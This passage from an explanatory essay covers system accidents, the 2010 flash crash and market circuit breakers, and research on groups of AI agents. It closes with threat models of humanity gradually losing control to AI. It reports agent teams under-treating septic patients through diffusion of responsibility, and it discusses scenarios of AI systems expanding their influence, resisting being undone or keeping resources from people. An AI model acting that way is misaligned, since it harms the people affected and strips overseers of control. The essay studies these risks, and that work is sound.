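Several parts failed at Three Mile Island, so it is a less pure case than the lander. Perrow used the term "system accident" for an unexpected interaction of several failures, each of which would have been minor on its own.

Perrow thought the risk of these accidents depends on interactive complexity and tight coupling. In an interactively complex system, parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators can't see or quickly understand. He called systems without much of this complexity linear. A tightly coupled system has little slack, so each step quickly triggers the next, and people can't pause the process or substitute something else.

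| | Tightly coupled | Loosely coupled |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Dams, railways | Post offices, most factories |
| Complex | Nuclear power stations, chemical plants, space missions | Universities, research firms |

A change in one university department may have baffling effects in another, but people usually have a term or two to sort them out. When a dam fails, events move fast but are easy to follow. In a nuclear power station, operators may have to understand baffling events within minutes.

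Perrow didn't think better management could solve this. Complexity requires people on the spot to be free to improvise, while tight coupling requires them to immediately obey rules set in advance at the centre, and he argued that one organisation cannot do both. Extra safety equipment can also create new interactions. At the Fermi reactor near Detroit in 1966, a piece of metal that designers had added late as a safety measure came loose and blocked the coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

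Perrow wanted to abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons but keep chemical plants and airliners and try to improve them, though he classed all four as complex and tightly coupled. Besides complexity and coupling, he considered how much harm an accident could do and what people could use instead.

### Organisations that seldom fail

In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, researchers at Berkeley, studied organisations that had far fewer accidents than Perrow's theory seemed to predict. One was the crew of an aircraft carrier, who launched and landed planes in quick succession on a moving deck crowded with fuel and weapons. In quiet periods the crew followed a strict hierarchy. When the pace rose, whoever knew most about a problem made the decisions, whatever their rank, and even a junior sailor could stop a landing. If this is right, an organisation can meet Perrow's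 two demands at different times.

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against the safety record of American nuclear weapons and concluded in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that Perrow's fitted better. In one of his cases, from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard in Duluth shot at a figure climbing a fence, probably a bear, and raised the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring instead set off the alarm for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his lights and stopped them. Nobody had anticipated this sequence of events, which supports Perrow, but the officer's success in stopping the fighters supports his critics.

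Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the debate confuses safety with reliability. The lander crashed even though its parts were reliable. A plant that shuts itself down at the slightest sign of trouble is unreliable but may be very safe. In her view, safety is an emergent property of a system, so nobody can say whether a valve is safe without knowing what it is connected to. She treats an accident as a failure to keep the whole system within safe limits, and she counts managers and regulators among the system's controllers.

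Barrett and colleagues describe how analysts apply this view. The analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the system states that could lead to them. Then they draw a diagram of who controls what and what information comes back, and look for control actions that would be unsafe. The lander's engines must run until it is on the ground, so an analyst would ask what could make the software stop them early, and that question might have exposed the problem with the legs.

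The method still depends on somebody thinking of the right question. Carlucci and colleagues accept that different analysts would plausibly find different hazards in the same system. But Leveson answers Perrow's pessimism well by pointing out that people design these systems and can often remove an interaction or add some slack.

#### Evidence that could settle it

It is hard to decide between the two theories from accident records alone, because an admirer of high-reliability organisations can say after an accident that this one was badly run, and a follower of Perrow can say after thirty safe years that the accident hasn't come yet. The airlines' record does count against the gloomiest reading of Perrow, though he had expected that flying could be made safer. By the MIT statistician Arnold Barnett's figures, a passenger's risk of dying fell from about one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77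 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22.

A fairer test would classify systems in advance, count their accidents and near-accidents per hour of operation, and compare well-run and badly run organisations within each class. Perrow's theory predicts that in complex, tightly coupled systems, better management will eventually stop reducing risk while the risk is still well above zero. One could also loosen a system's coupling without changing its complexity and see whether disasters become rarer. Regulators did something like this to the American stock market after 2010.

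### The flash crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered in little more than half an hour. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the CFTC and SEC, the two federal agencies that regulate futures and securities. The trouble started in the market for the E-mini, an electronically traded futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues later analysed every trade in that market, covering more than 15,000 accounts.

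Prices were already falling that day because of worries about European government debt. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it held. It used a program with a target of selling 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how fast the sale went.

At first other traders absorbed the sales. Some were high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell many times a second and try to hold very little at any moment. Others bought E-minis and sold the underlying shares, which spread the selling to the stock market. Between 2:41 and 2:44 the E-mini fell about 3 per cent.

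The high-frequency traders then began selling contracts to one another. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold, according to the official findings quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. These trades counted toward trading volume, which the fund's program used to set how much it sold. If 100,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, for example, the program would aim to sell 9,000 in the next. If fast traders raised the total to 200,000 by trading among themselves, it would aim to sell 18,000, even though nobody new wanted to buy.

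By 2:45:28 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and buyers' waiting orders had shrunk to less than 1 per cent of their level that morning. At that moment an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, which runs the E-mini market, stopped trades for five seconds, though traders could still place and cancel orders. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise, even though the fund's program kept selling until 2:51. By 3:08 the E-mini was back near its earlier level.

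The five-second pause covered only the E-mini, and the worst prices came afterwards, in individual shares. Between 2:40 and 3:00, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of 2:40. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reported that the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies was down nearly 1,000 points at its lowest, and that about $1 trillion of market value had briefly vanished. The market closed about 3 per cent down.

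Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders, an obvious suspect, did not change how they traded when prices fell. On that day and the three before it, the 16 busiest accounts together never held more than about 4,000 contracts. They could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000, and they had never agreed to. Shortly before the pause, they quickly sold about 2,000 contracts while the price fell further. A 2010 draft of *The Flash Crash* concluded that the fast traders had not started the crash but had made it worse by trading as they always did.

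Some of the trading that day was dishonest. Navinder Sarao, a London trader, later pleaded guilty to manipulating the E-mini market with large orders that he meant to cancel. His contribution to the crash is disputed, and so is the role of the fund's program. But the crash didn't require any computer to malfunction, and no participant had chosen a trillion-dollar fall.

### Trading pauses as system-level controls

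Regulators put most of their effort into rules for the market as a whole, which apply whichever algorithms are running, rather than into finding and banning the algorithm at fault.

Since 2013, a rule called Limit Up–Limit Down has kept each share's price within a band around its average over the previous five minutes. For most large companies, the band is 5 per cent either way. If the average is $100, nobody can trade below $95 or above $105. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for at least five minutes. A trade 60 per cent away from the recent price is now practically impossible during normal hours.

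Regulators had introduced pauses for the entire market in 1988, after the crash of October 1987. But in 2010 the market had to fall 10 per cent to trigger one, and it fell only about 9 per cent in the flash crash. Regulators lowered the threshold in 2012. A fall of 7 per cent in the S&P 500 now stops trading for 15 minutes, a fall of 13 per cent stops it again, and a fall of 20 per cent ends the day's trading. The first two pauses don't apply after 3:25 p.m.

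The new market-wide pauses went unused until the pandemic reached the United States. The MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) gives the times and closing prices:

| Date in March 2020 | Time of the pause | Lowest point that day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9:34 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 | 9:35 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 | 9:30 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
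| 18 | 12:56 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

More than 9,000 securities promptly stopped trading at each pause. About 5,000 options trades went through late, and the exchanges cancelled them. The index fell further after every pause, but its decline never reached 13 per cent.

The Working Group, which represented exchanges and trading firms, concluded that the pauses had calmed the market. Investment Executive reported that a study by the exchanges' trade group agreed, but found that the gap between buying and selling prices widened afterwards. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022), which made the rules permanent, seems right to be more cautious. The SEC was satisfied that the pauses worked mechanically and did no apparent harm, but found the evidence of a calming effect inconclusive. Three of the four pauses came within six minutes of the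 opening, so there was hardly any earlier trading to compare with, and prices normally become steadier as the morning goes on.

Trading pauses can also backfire. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that a 5 per cent fall in the market would pause trading for 15 minutes and a 7 per cent fall would end it for the day. Traders seem to have rushed to sell before a halt. The market closed early twice in four days, the second time within half an hour of opening, and regulators suspended the rule. On one day in August 2015, American markets paused trading in individual shares nearly 1,300 times. Many of these pauses were in funds that hold other shares, and they made it harder to work out what those funds were worth.

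Other countries still use market-wide pauses. Goldman and Towfighi (2026) reported in *Wall Street is getting trampled by an AI sell-off* that South Korea's main index fell 10 per cent on 23 June 2026 and trading stopped for 20 minutes, with no obvious cause for the panic.

### Groups of AI agents

Researchers can rerun a crash among AI agents many times, changing one thing at a time, which nobody can do with a stock market. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes an experiment in which nine agents chose between two services, one that could complete six jobs and one that could complete two.

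A little arithmetic shows how much can depend on the group alone. If each agent independently picks the larger service three times out of four, the group completes 7.4 jobs on average. Now suppose that all nine base the choice on the same random number and therefore always choose alike. Each still picks the larger service three times out of four, but the group completes six jobs when they all go there and two when they all go to the other, for an average of

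0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 2 = 5.

The experimenters gave some groups one shared number and others a different number for each agent. In two of the models, the agents chose each service at nearly the same rate either way, but the groups' results differed markedly. Testing the agents one at a time would have shown almost no difference.

#### A team in which nobody checks the whole

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine copies of the same model (one manager and eight programmers). One task was to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 a patient on average. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Even treating only the 27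 septic patients needed to reach 95 per cent brings the average to $1,445, so the agents had to decide which goal to sacrifice.

Teams sacrificed more patients than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models in the study, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 1 and 5 points for two less capable models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A model's record on one task therefore did not reliably predict how a team of its copies would do on another.

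Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. The programmers finished their own modules, but teams less often ran the whole program on real data, and agents that noticed missed cases were less likely to try to fix them. People usually want an agent to stay within its assigned task, so each one was arguably working as designed.

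The statistics support this explanation for the sepsis task. Single agents scored 24 points higher than teams across the five models. After the researchers adjusted for whether anyone had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to 4 points. This is a correlation, and it relies on another AI model's reading of the transcripts. The correlation was weaker for the news task.

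Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The most reliable measure was to have the manager write a safety specification for the whole system and to make one programmer responsible for its safety, with authority to change anybody's files. On the sepsis task, this raised teams' scores by 32 points, enough to match single agents. On the news task, it brought most models close to the single agent's level but left Opus 4.6 about 8 points short. All the models came from one company, so it isn't clear how widely the measure works.

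#### Agents with different users

The agents in those teams shared an assignment. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that each served a different person and had to share something, such as a computing budget. They compared these teams with a coordinator, a single agent that served everybody. Claude Opus 5 achieved the following shares of the best possible result:

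| What the users shared | Coordinator | One agent each, with messaging |
|---|---|---|
| An overnight computing budget | 64% | 30% |
| A queue for adding code before a deadline | 92% | 81% |
| A full clinic calendar, with facts arriving over several calls | 85% | 70% |

In a fourth setting, group orders and bookings, coordinators honoured one user's special request about twice as often as teams did.

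The causes varied. With the computing budget, many agents in large teams did nothing. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen. In the group orders, the special request nearly always went to the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent had placed it before the message arrived.

Blocking each order on the platform until the agent had read its messages helped. When the researchers reran failed group orders with Opus 5, 46 per cent succeeded without any changes and 73 per cent succeeded with the block. Letting only a lead agent place the order hardly helped, at 47 per cent. At the clinic, firmer instructions about booking urgent patients raised teams of Opus 5 from 71 to 95 per cent, above the coordinator's 84.

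The researchers could use these remedies because they ran the platform and wrote every agent's instructions. Paliskara and colleagues point out that a shared workspace that develops on its own may have nobody who can appoint a leader.

### Controlling what nobody can predict

Emergent behaviour may be controllable even when nobody can predict it, because a designer may still be able to bound, interrupt or reverse it. A thermostat, for example, holds a room at 20 °C without a weather forecast. A controller's goal may be just to keep a system within limits, whatever the system does inside them.

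The price bands limit how far a share can move in a few minutes, and nobody had to foresee which programs would interact to move it. Either bookseller could have done the same by adding a maximum price to its formula. But a limit protects only against what somebody has chosen to measure. The market-wide pauses restrict only how fast prices fall, so the market could fall 2 per cent a day for 20 trading days, losing a third of its value, without triggering one.

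Interrupting a system requires someone or something fast enough to do it. The E-mini fell 1.7 per cent in the last 15 seconds before trading paused. At that rate, it would have fallen several percentage points in the minute a supervisor might need to understand the screen. Carlucci and colleagues point out more generally that delays in monitoring can make an otherwise sound intervention useless.

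The system also has to be safe to stop. Investors can wait out a 15-minute trading halt, but an airliner can't stop in mid-air while its crew works out what is wrong. At Three Mile Island, the nuclear chain reaction stopped automatically within seconds, as designed, but the fuel went on giving off heat, which melted the core over the following hours.

Even when people cannot limit or interrupt a system's behaviour in time, they may be able to undo its effects. On the evening of 6 May 2010, the exchanges cancelled the trades made at the most extreme prices, because they had a record of every trade and the authority to void it. The Skolts also knew what snowmobiles had done to their reindeer, but nobody could undo the round-ups and make the herd tame again.

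## Competition and the gradual loss of control to AI

Skolt families who could not afford snowmobiles ended up leaving herding, although nobody had ordered the Skolts to buy them. In 2015 Allan Dafoe based a theory on this kind of selection and called it military-economic adaptationism. On this theory, societies choose their technologies, but rivals outgrow or conquer the societies that choose less competitive ones. Eventually, most of the remaining societies use much the same competitive technologies, and an observer may conclude that technology followed a logic of its own.

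Under this theory, Ellul and the historians of the bicycle can both be partly right, at different scales. Someone who studies one government for ten years will find ministers who argue, delay and change their minds, while a comparison of continents over three centuries will show railways and rifles nearly everywhere.

Countries that forgo a profitable technology can fall behind their rivals even as their own output grows. Suppose that countries producing 90 per cent of the world's output forgo the technology and grow by 3 per cent a year, while the rest adopt it and grow by 5 per cent. The countries that held back still produce 86 per cent of the total after 20 years, and 57 per cent after a century. If the technology lets its adopters grow by 30 per cent a year, the others produce only 8 per cent of the total after 20 years. In either case, the countries that held back produce about 80 per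 cent more after 20 years than they did at the start, and nobody has forced them to do anything. Their relative decline matters a great deal if their rivals want their territory or bid for the same oil, and much less if they don't.

Japan is a familiar example. Under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603, the country made fewer and fewer guns, though historians dispute how far this went. It could do this because it was an island at peace, with little foreign contact. In 1853 American warships arrived to demand access to Japanese ports, and within a few decades Japan had rebuilt its army and government on Western models.

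But rivalry doesn't guarantee that a state will adapt. In *Best Practices and Elite Belief*, Haym and Motin ask why Meiji Japan modernised its state while Qing China failed to. China also faced foreign threats, and the Qing dynasty fell in 1912. This fits Dafoe's theory, in which governments can still make weak choices but suffer for them.

### Whether rivalry speeds up adoption

In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad tested whether countries adopt new technology faster when they have more to fear from one another. They used yearly figures on twenty technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008.

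Their measure of rivalry is how evenly states share the world's power. For each state, they average its shares of the world's population, city-dwellers, soldiers, military spending, iron and steel production, and energy use. They then calculate

concentration = √[(Σπ² − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)]

where π is a state's average share and n is the number of states. Four equal states score 0. If one state has 70 per cent of the power and three others have 10 per cent each, the score is √[(0.52 − 0.25)/0.75] = 0.6. In Milner and Solstad's model, a weak state backs down from a much stronger one, while two states of similar strength may both escalate. Governments therefore have more reason to modernise when concentration is low.

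Milner and Solstad estimate that a one-standard-deviation fall in concentration, from 0.28 to 0.24, goes with a rise in the average growth of technology use per person from 4.26 to 5.6 per cent a year, or about 31 per cent faster adoption. When they dropped televisions and cash machines, which are little use against a foreign threat, the relationship became about 20 per cent stronger.

The main analysis has 82,567 observations, but this number overstates the strength of the evidence. Concentration has only one value a year for the whole world, so the data contain fewer than 200 values of it, and those for neighbouring years are similar. Milner and Solstad also ran the test on 188 yearly averages, where concentration alone accounts for about 40 per cent of the variation in adoption. Earlier changes in concentration helped to predict later adoption, but not the other way round. This supports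 their view that changes in concentration came first, although something else could have driven both.

Sweden's first railways show how competitive pressure may work. For more than 25 years, members of parliament debated and rejected state funding. Large landowners disliked the political effects they expected from industry, and some opponents said railways might spread cholera. Soon after the Crimean War broke out in October 1853, parliament agreed to large public investments, whose supporters compared railways to fortifications. By the early 1870s the state was spending nearly 15 per cent of its revenue on building railways.

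The Swedish government still made a choice, after choosing otherwise for 25 years. Milner and Solstad's results support the part of Dafoe's theory in which rivalry pushes governments towards new technology. Milner and Solstad did not test whether rivals then eliminate the governments that refuse it.

### Disasters without a culprit

Writers on AI have used similar reasoning to argue that people could lose control of their society even if no machine rebelled. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made an early version of this argument in *What failure looks like* (2019). He thought the usual picture of AI catastrophe, in which a powerful and malicious AI takes its makers by surprise, was probably wrong.

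Christiano's story has two parts. In the first, machine learning makes people much better at getting what they can measure, and they gradually pursue those things at the expense of what they really want. For example, an AI that a police force trains to reduce the number of reported crimes may do so by discouraging people from reporting them. In the second part, which unlike the first requires AI with aims of its own, training produces some systems that try to expand their influence, and these may eventually cause a sudden breakdown.

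Andrew Critch took the idea further in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), which tells several stories of human extinction that no single person or machine causes. A robust agent-agnostic process depends little on which agents carry out which parts of it. Critch gives wars and economies as examples. If one company refuses to replace its staff with machines and loses its customers to a cheaper rival that does, the replacement still happens at a different company.

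In one of Critch's stories, companies automate their work and then prefer to deal with other automated companies, because these respond faster. Eventually the companies supply one another with everything they need. They no longer depend on human workers or customers, and they have no business reason to protect either.

Christiano objected that a company whose AI faithfully served its shareholders could join the same network and produce just as efficiently. He asked at what point the company would use its resources against the shareholders' interests. If every machine does what its owner wants, the owners ought to receive what the machines produce. Anyone who still expects a disaster has to explain how people lose influence while their machines obey them.

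### How people could lose influence step by step

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, offer such an explanation. They call an institution aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want, and argue roughly as follows:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people.
2. AI reduces that need.
3. Competition rewards those who replace people with AI.
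4. When people lose influence over one of these institutions, they find it harder to keep influence over the others.
5. So people could lose influence over all of them, perhaps permanently, without any AI seizing power.

Most people have money to buy things like coffee because somebody needs their work. Wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60 per cent of American output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. Kulveit and colleagues expect that if AI did most of the work, less money would reach households and businesses would have less reason to supply what households want.

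States need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. Even a dictator has to avoid antagonising his soldiers too much, since they may refuse an order or join a coup. Chin and colleagues describe elections as another form of control, because voters limit what a government can do while staying in power. They add that a government can limit voters in return, for example by restricting speech, and that AI may help those in power more than anyone else. They point out that systems made of people are less likely to fail all at once. Ten thousand soldiers might split over an unlawful order, while ten thousand copies of one AI model would probably all refuse it or all obey.

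Ideas have always needed people to carry them, so a belief that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this limit would weaken if AI systems wrote, spread and responded to much of the cultural material in circulation, because a belief harmful to people could then spread without people to carry it.

Competition adds pressure at each stage of the gradual loss of control to AI. A company that requires human approval for every decision may lose to one that doesn't, and a government may fear falling behind a rival state. Expectations can also speed up this loss. A student who thinks AI will soon do a job has less reason to train for it, and the resulting shortage of skilled people gives employers another reason to buy AI.

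Institutions may fail to keep one another in check. If a government taxes the profits of automated companies and pays every citizen an income, it solves the immediate economic problem, but citizens then depend on a state that no longer depends on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because people's welfare then depends on the state continuing to serve them. Companies can also spend their new wealth on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

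People can lose control without becoming poor. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable or grow richer while deciding less and less, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to obtain food, land or energy. In the earlier calculation, the countries whose share of output fell to 8 per cent while their output grew experienced only relative disempowerment.

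#### Why obedient machines would not be enough

People could lose influence even if every AI serves its user. In a hypothetical country, a general strike can force the government to negotiate only while people do at least half of the essential jobs. A hundred employers each control 1 per cent of those jobs. Each asks an obedient AI how to cut costs, and each AI correctly recommends replacing the staff.

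When the fifty-first employer agrees to replace its workers with AI, the general strike loses its force. The employer wanted lower costs and got them, and neither it nor the AI set out to weaken the public's control over the government. If this employer had refused, the next one to agree would have had the same effect. Every citizen loses some influence over the government, including the employers, who may also want a government that has to listen.

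This answers part of Christiano's question. An AI can do what its user immediately wants while its use removes something that the user and everybody else relied on. Kulveit and colleagues write that society can drift away from human interests even while each AI system follows "the local specification of its goals". The example doesn't show whether a better adviser would have warned the employers in time or helped them agree on a limit.

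#### The comparison with a power grid

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, adds that as people hand over more decisions to AI, they lose the skills to take them back, and essential services come to rely on it. Society could then not shut off its AI without immense damage, just as it could not shut off its power grid.

The comparison is apt for stopping AI but is less informative about redirecting it, since governments have redirected power grids that nobody could do without. Dependence on AI would therefore not by itself prevent people from changing what it does. More worryingly, AI that advised ministers, drafted laws and produced most of the news could, unlike a power grid, influence whether anyone tried to change it.

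### Whether institutions serve only those they need

The first premise is easy to overstate. Governments pay pensions to people who will never work again, and they protect children whose severe disabilities mean they will never work. Norway found large oil deposits in 1969 and has earned enormous sums from them, but it remains a democracy with generous public services. Law, custom and sympathy are evidently part of the reason governments look after people.

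Kulveit and colleagues cite oil states as evidence for the other side. Governments funded by oil can often ignore their citizens, because they collect little tax from them and can buy the loyalty of the army and the rich. Norway is an exception, but it was already a democracy when it found oil, and it still taxes its people. It also needs Norwegians to run its courts, police and armed forces, so even Norway doesn't show what a state would do if it needed nobody, and no such state has ever existed.

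This makes the premise hard to test. Kulveit and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they say that we have never seen these institutions without human participation. They propose tracking the change by measuring AI's share of economic output, its share of major company decisions, and how much democratic procedures still influence policy. If AI took over much of the economy and governments kept responding to voters as before, that would be evidence against their argument.

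### Whether AI will stop needing people

Labour's steady share of American output is also an argument against the second premise. The share held steady as tractors, assembly lines and computers spread, and workers who lost one kind of job found others. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines replaced people in narrow tasks, whereas AI may be able to do both the old jobs and the new ones. Past experience can't settle this, because no earlier machine could do nearly everything.

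People may keep some jobs because customers or laws require a human. Many people will want a human priest or judge even if a machine performs well. But these requirements keep people employed only as long as somebody with money or authority insists on them.

The shift from human workers to independent machines is also unlikely to be direct. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, predicts that people will first compete against teams of people working with AI assistants. For a time, then, some people would gain influence as others lost it. Those who gained would have little reason to complain, which could make collective resistance harder to organise.

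AI systems also need people to make chips, maintain the power supply and repair what breaks. The novelist Samuel Butler suggested in the nineteenth century that machines might treat people kindly for this reason. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) finds that such dependence can favour helpful behaviour. In its model, AI systems sometimes fail and people decide which ones to restore. Helpfulness spreads if people restore the helpful systems first, because it protects a system from being lost for good, but it brings no advantage if they restore every system alike. If AI becomes autonomous enough to restore itself, its numbers can keep growing while the human population declines.

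*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) therefore recommends monitoring how far AI still needs human labour, chips and power, as well as how capable it is. It also gives a condition for penalties. Suppose that well-behaved AI systems leave a fraction h of all resources to people. A system that leaves nothing gains up to h, so the expected penalty has to be at least that large. If people catch an offender with probability q and then take away L, the condition is

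qL ≥ h.

If h is 20 per cent and the chance of detection is 50 per cent, the penalty has to be at least 40 per cent of all resources. People who depend on AI for food and electricity may be unable to impose a penalty that large, even when they know who the offender is.

### Whether people would let it happen

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks this account of gradual loss of control is too smooth. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that it treats people as onlookers, includes only feedback loops that make matters worse, and leaves out the negative feedback by which societies have often slowed or redirected a technology.

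Jedlička gives many examples of resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike partly over AI, protesters have held hunger strikes, and some opponents have tried to sabotage AI models by putting misleading material into their training data. He also notes that the workers whom AI threatens are often highly skilled, so they may organise better than the textile workers could.

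Jedlička also expects different regions to diverge. The European Union has stricter AI law and a tradition of social protection, while the Chinese Communist Party has tight control over companies and public debate. He therefore thinks it unlikely that a single process will disempower everyone in the same way. He proposes that the expectation of very powerful AI could cause an upheaval before such AI exists, which he calls a social singularity. A prediction that people will lose control might then prove false because it frightened them into action.

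Milner and Solstad's review of earlier research supports Jedlička on the strength of resistance. Firms, workers and voters routinely obstruct new technologies, and in one study they cite, the influence of lobbies accounts for about half of the variation in how fast technologies spread. This record gives reason to doubt that companies will adopt AI as soon as it becomes cheaper. But according to the same research, foreign competition helps governments override the opposition, as Sweden's government did with the landowners.

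Jedlička is somewhat unfair to Kulveit and colleagues. They consider whether institutions will check one another, and argue that such checks can fail or backfire. They also discuss revolution, though only to suggest that AI surveillance and AI-run security forces could prevent it. He is right that they give the subject little space.

Resistance is also different from control. The machine-breakers did not get the outcome they wanted, and the government sent thousands of soldiers against them. The Hollywood writers did win a contract, after a 148-day strike in 2023, under which studios cannot require them to use AI. But they won because the studios still needed scripts from people. Their success is evidence that resistance can work while employers need workers, a condition that Kulveit and colleagues expect to disappear.

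Jedlička accepts that a revolt could fail and strengthen those already in power, and that the gradual loss of control might continue for a long time before unrest interrupted it. He also warns that societies which escaped earlier dangers may simply have been lucky. His argument gives a reason to think a quiet, uniform slide into powerlessness is less likely, but it is much less informative about whether people would have more influence after the conflict.

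### Whether AI could help people to act together

The hundred employers might avoid their problem if their AI advisers did more than cut costs. An adviser could warn its employer about the general strike, find the other ninety-nine, work out a limit and negotiate it with them. Kulveit and colleagues themselves recommend developing AI delegates that represent people faithfully, along with tools for forecasting and collective bargaining. People have often failed to act together because talking to thousands of strangers takes too long, and AI could greatly reduce that time.

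Easier communication would not remove every obstacle. Even if each commuter in Braess's example had a brilliant assistant, they would all still be tempted by the shortcut, so the assistants would have to help them make promises they couldn't break. In some experiments, AI agents with separate users did worse than a single coordinator, which also suggests that giving everyone an AI agent is not enough.

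*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* recommends building ways to commit AI to future terms while people can still halt its development. The timing matters because a negotiator needs something to offer or withhold. Better bargaining tools would help a union if the employer needs its members, but would do little for people whose work, taxes and consent nobody needed any longer.

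Aligned AI makes many more agreements possible, but people still have to want the ones that protect human influence, and not everybody would. Companies could use the tools to coordinate their lobbying, and states could use them to form alliances against rivals.

### Whether dependence is permanent

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes delegation from permanent disempowerment. It describes a chain in which people first transfer important decisions to AI, then lose meaningful influence, and finally lose any realistic way to regain it. Each step needs its own evidence. People who have delegated a decision may still have the right to overrule the AI, another system to replace it with, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

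Growing reliance on AI can lead to a loss of control, but writers sometimes treat the two as the same. A hospital that uses AI to read scans still controls how they are read if its radiologists can do the work and its managers can cancel the contract. If the radiologists leave and nobody trains new ones, the managers can still cancel, but the hospital would struggle to read scans without the AI.

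On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano described how the last step might happen. He imagined people delegating their work to something like 100 billion AI employees. By then, people would have no other way to get it done, and the AI workforce would be powerful enough to stop them from taking the work back. Nearly all the workers in the world would be machines that did not want the change undone.

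The first of these reasons could apply even to entirely obedient AI, since a country might be unable to feed itself without it. The other two require AI that opposes its users. An obedient AI workforce would help to dismantle itself if asked, but somebody would have to decide to ask, and those who profited from it would object. Aligning individual machines is no less important when control is lost gradually, because dependence is much harder to reverse if the machines are not aligned.

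### Measures against one model, a type of AI and development as a whole

Laws can regulate a single AI model, a type of AI or the growth of the whole technology. Several proposals before the United States Congress in late 2026 differed in which of these they would regulate. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, described three of them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), and Reason magazine covered the proposed ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. None of the proposals had become law by 4 December.

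| What the measure acts on | Proposal | What it would leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| One model at a time | Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model | The number of approved models and what they replace |
| A type of AI | The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits | The spread of less capable AI |
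| Development within a country | The draft SAFE AI Act would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow | Development abroad |
| Development worldwide | An international agreement would give governments a shared ability to halt it | The use of AI that already exists |

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act also belongs in the first row. Like the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI draft, it would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block a dangerous model, but it sets no binding federal safety standards.

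Blocking or withdrawing a model can prevent the harm that model would do. The developer can stop running it on its own computers but can't recall copies that other people have downloaded. But customers who lose one model can usually switch to a competitor's. And a regulator that judges each model separately may approve a hundred that pass its safety tests without considering how many jobs or decisions they will take over together.

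A ban on a type of machine is broader, but somebody has to define the type. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the superintelligence ban in September 2026 and included precursor traits so that it would apply before a finished superintelligence existed. Their bill would also pause advanced AI development, which goes beyond banning a type. In November, Casar said a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, would be a priority in the next Congress.

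Kulveit and colleagues think that ordinary, incremental progress in AI would be enough to cause gradual disempowerment, so even a perfectly enforced ban on superintelligence might not prevent it. They suggest measures such as human oversight of critical decisions, limits on the assets that AI may own, and taxes on AI revenue to subsidise human work. These measures regulate how society uses AI, whichever model it uses, but they expect them to serve mostly as stopgaps. The more profit a rule prevents companies from making, the more they gain by evading it, and a country that adopts the rules alone may fall behind the others.

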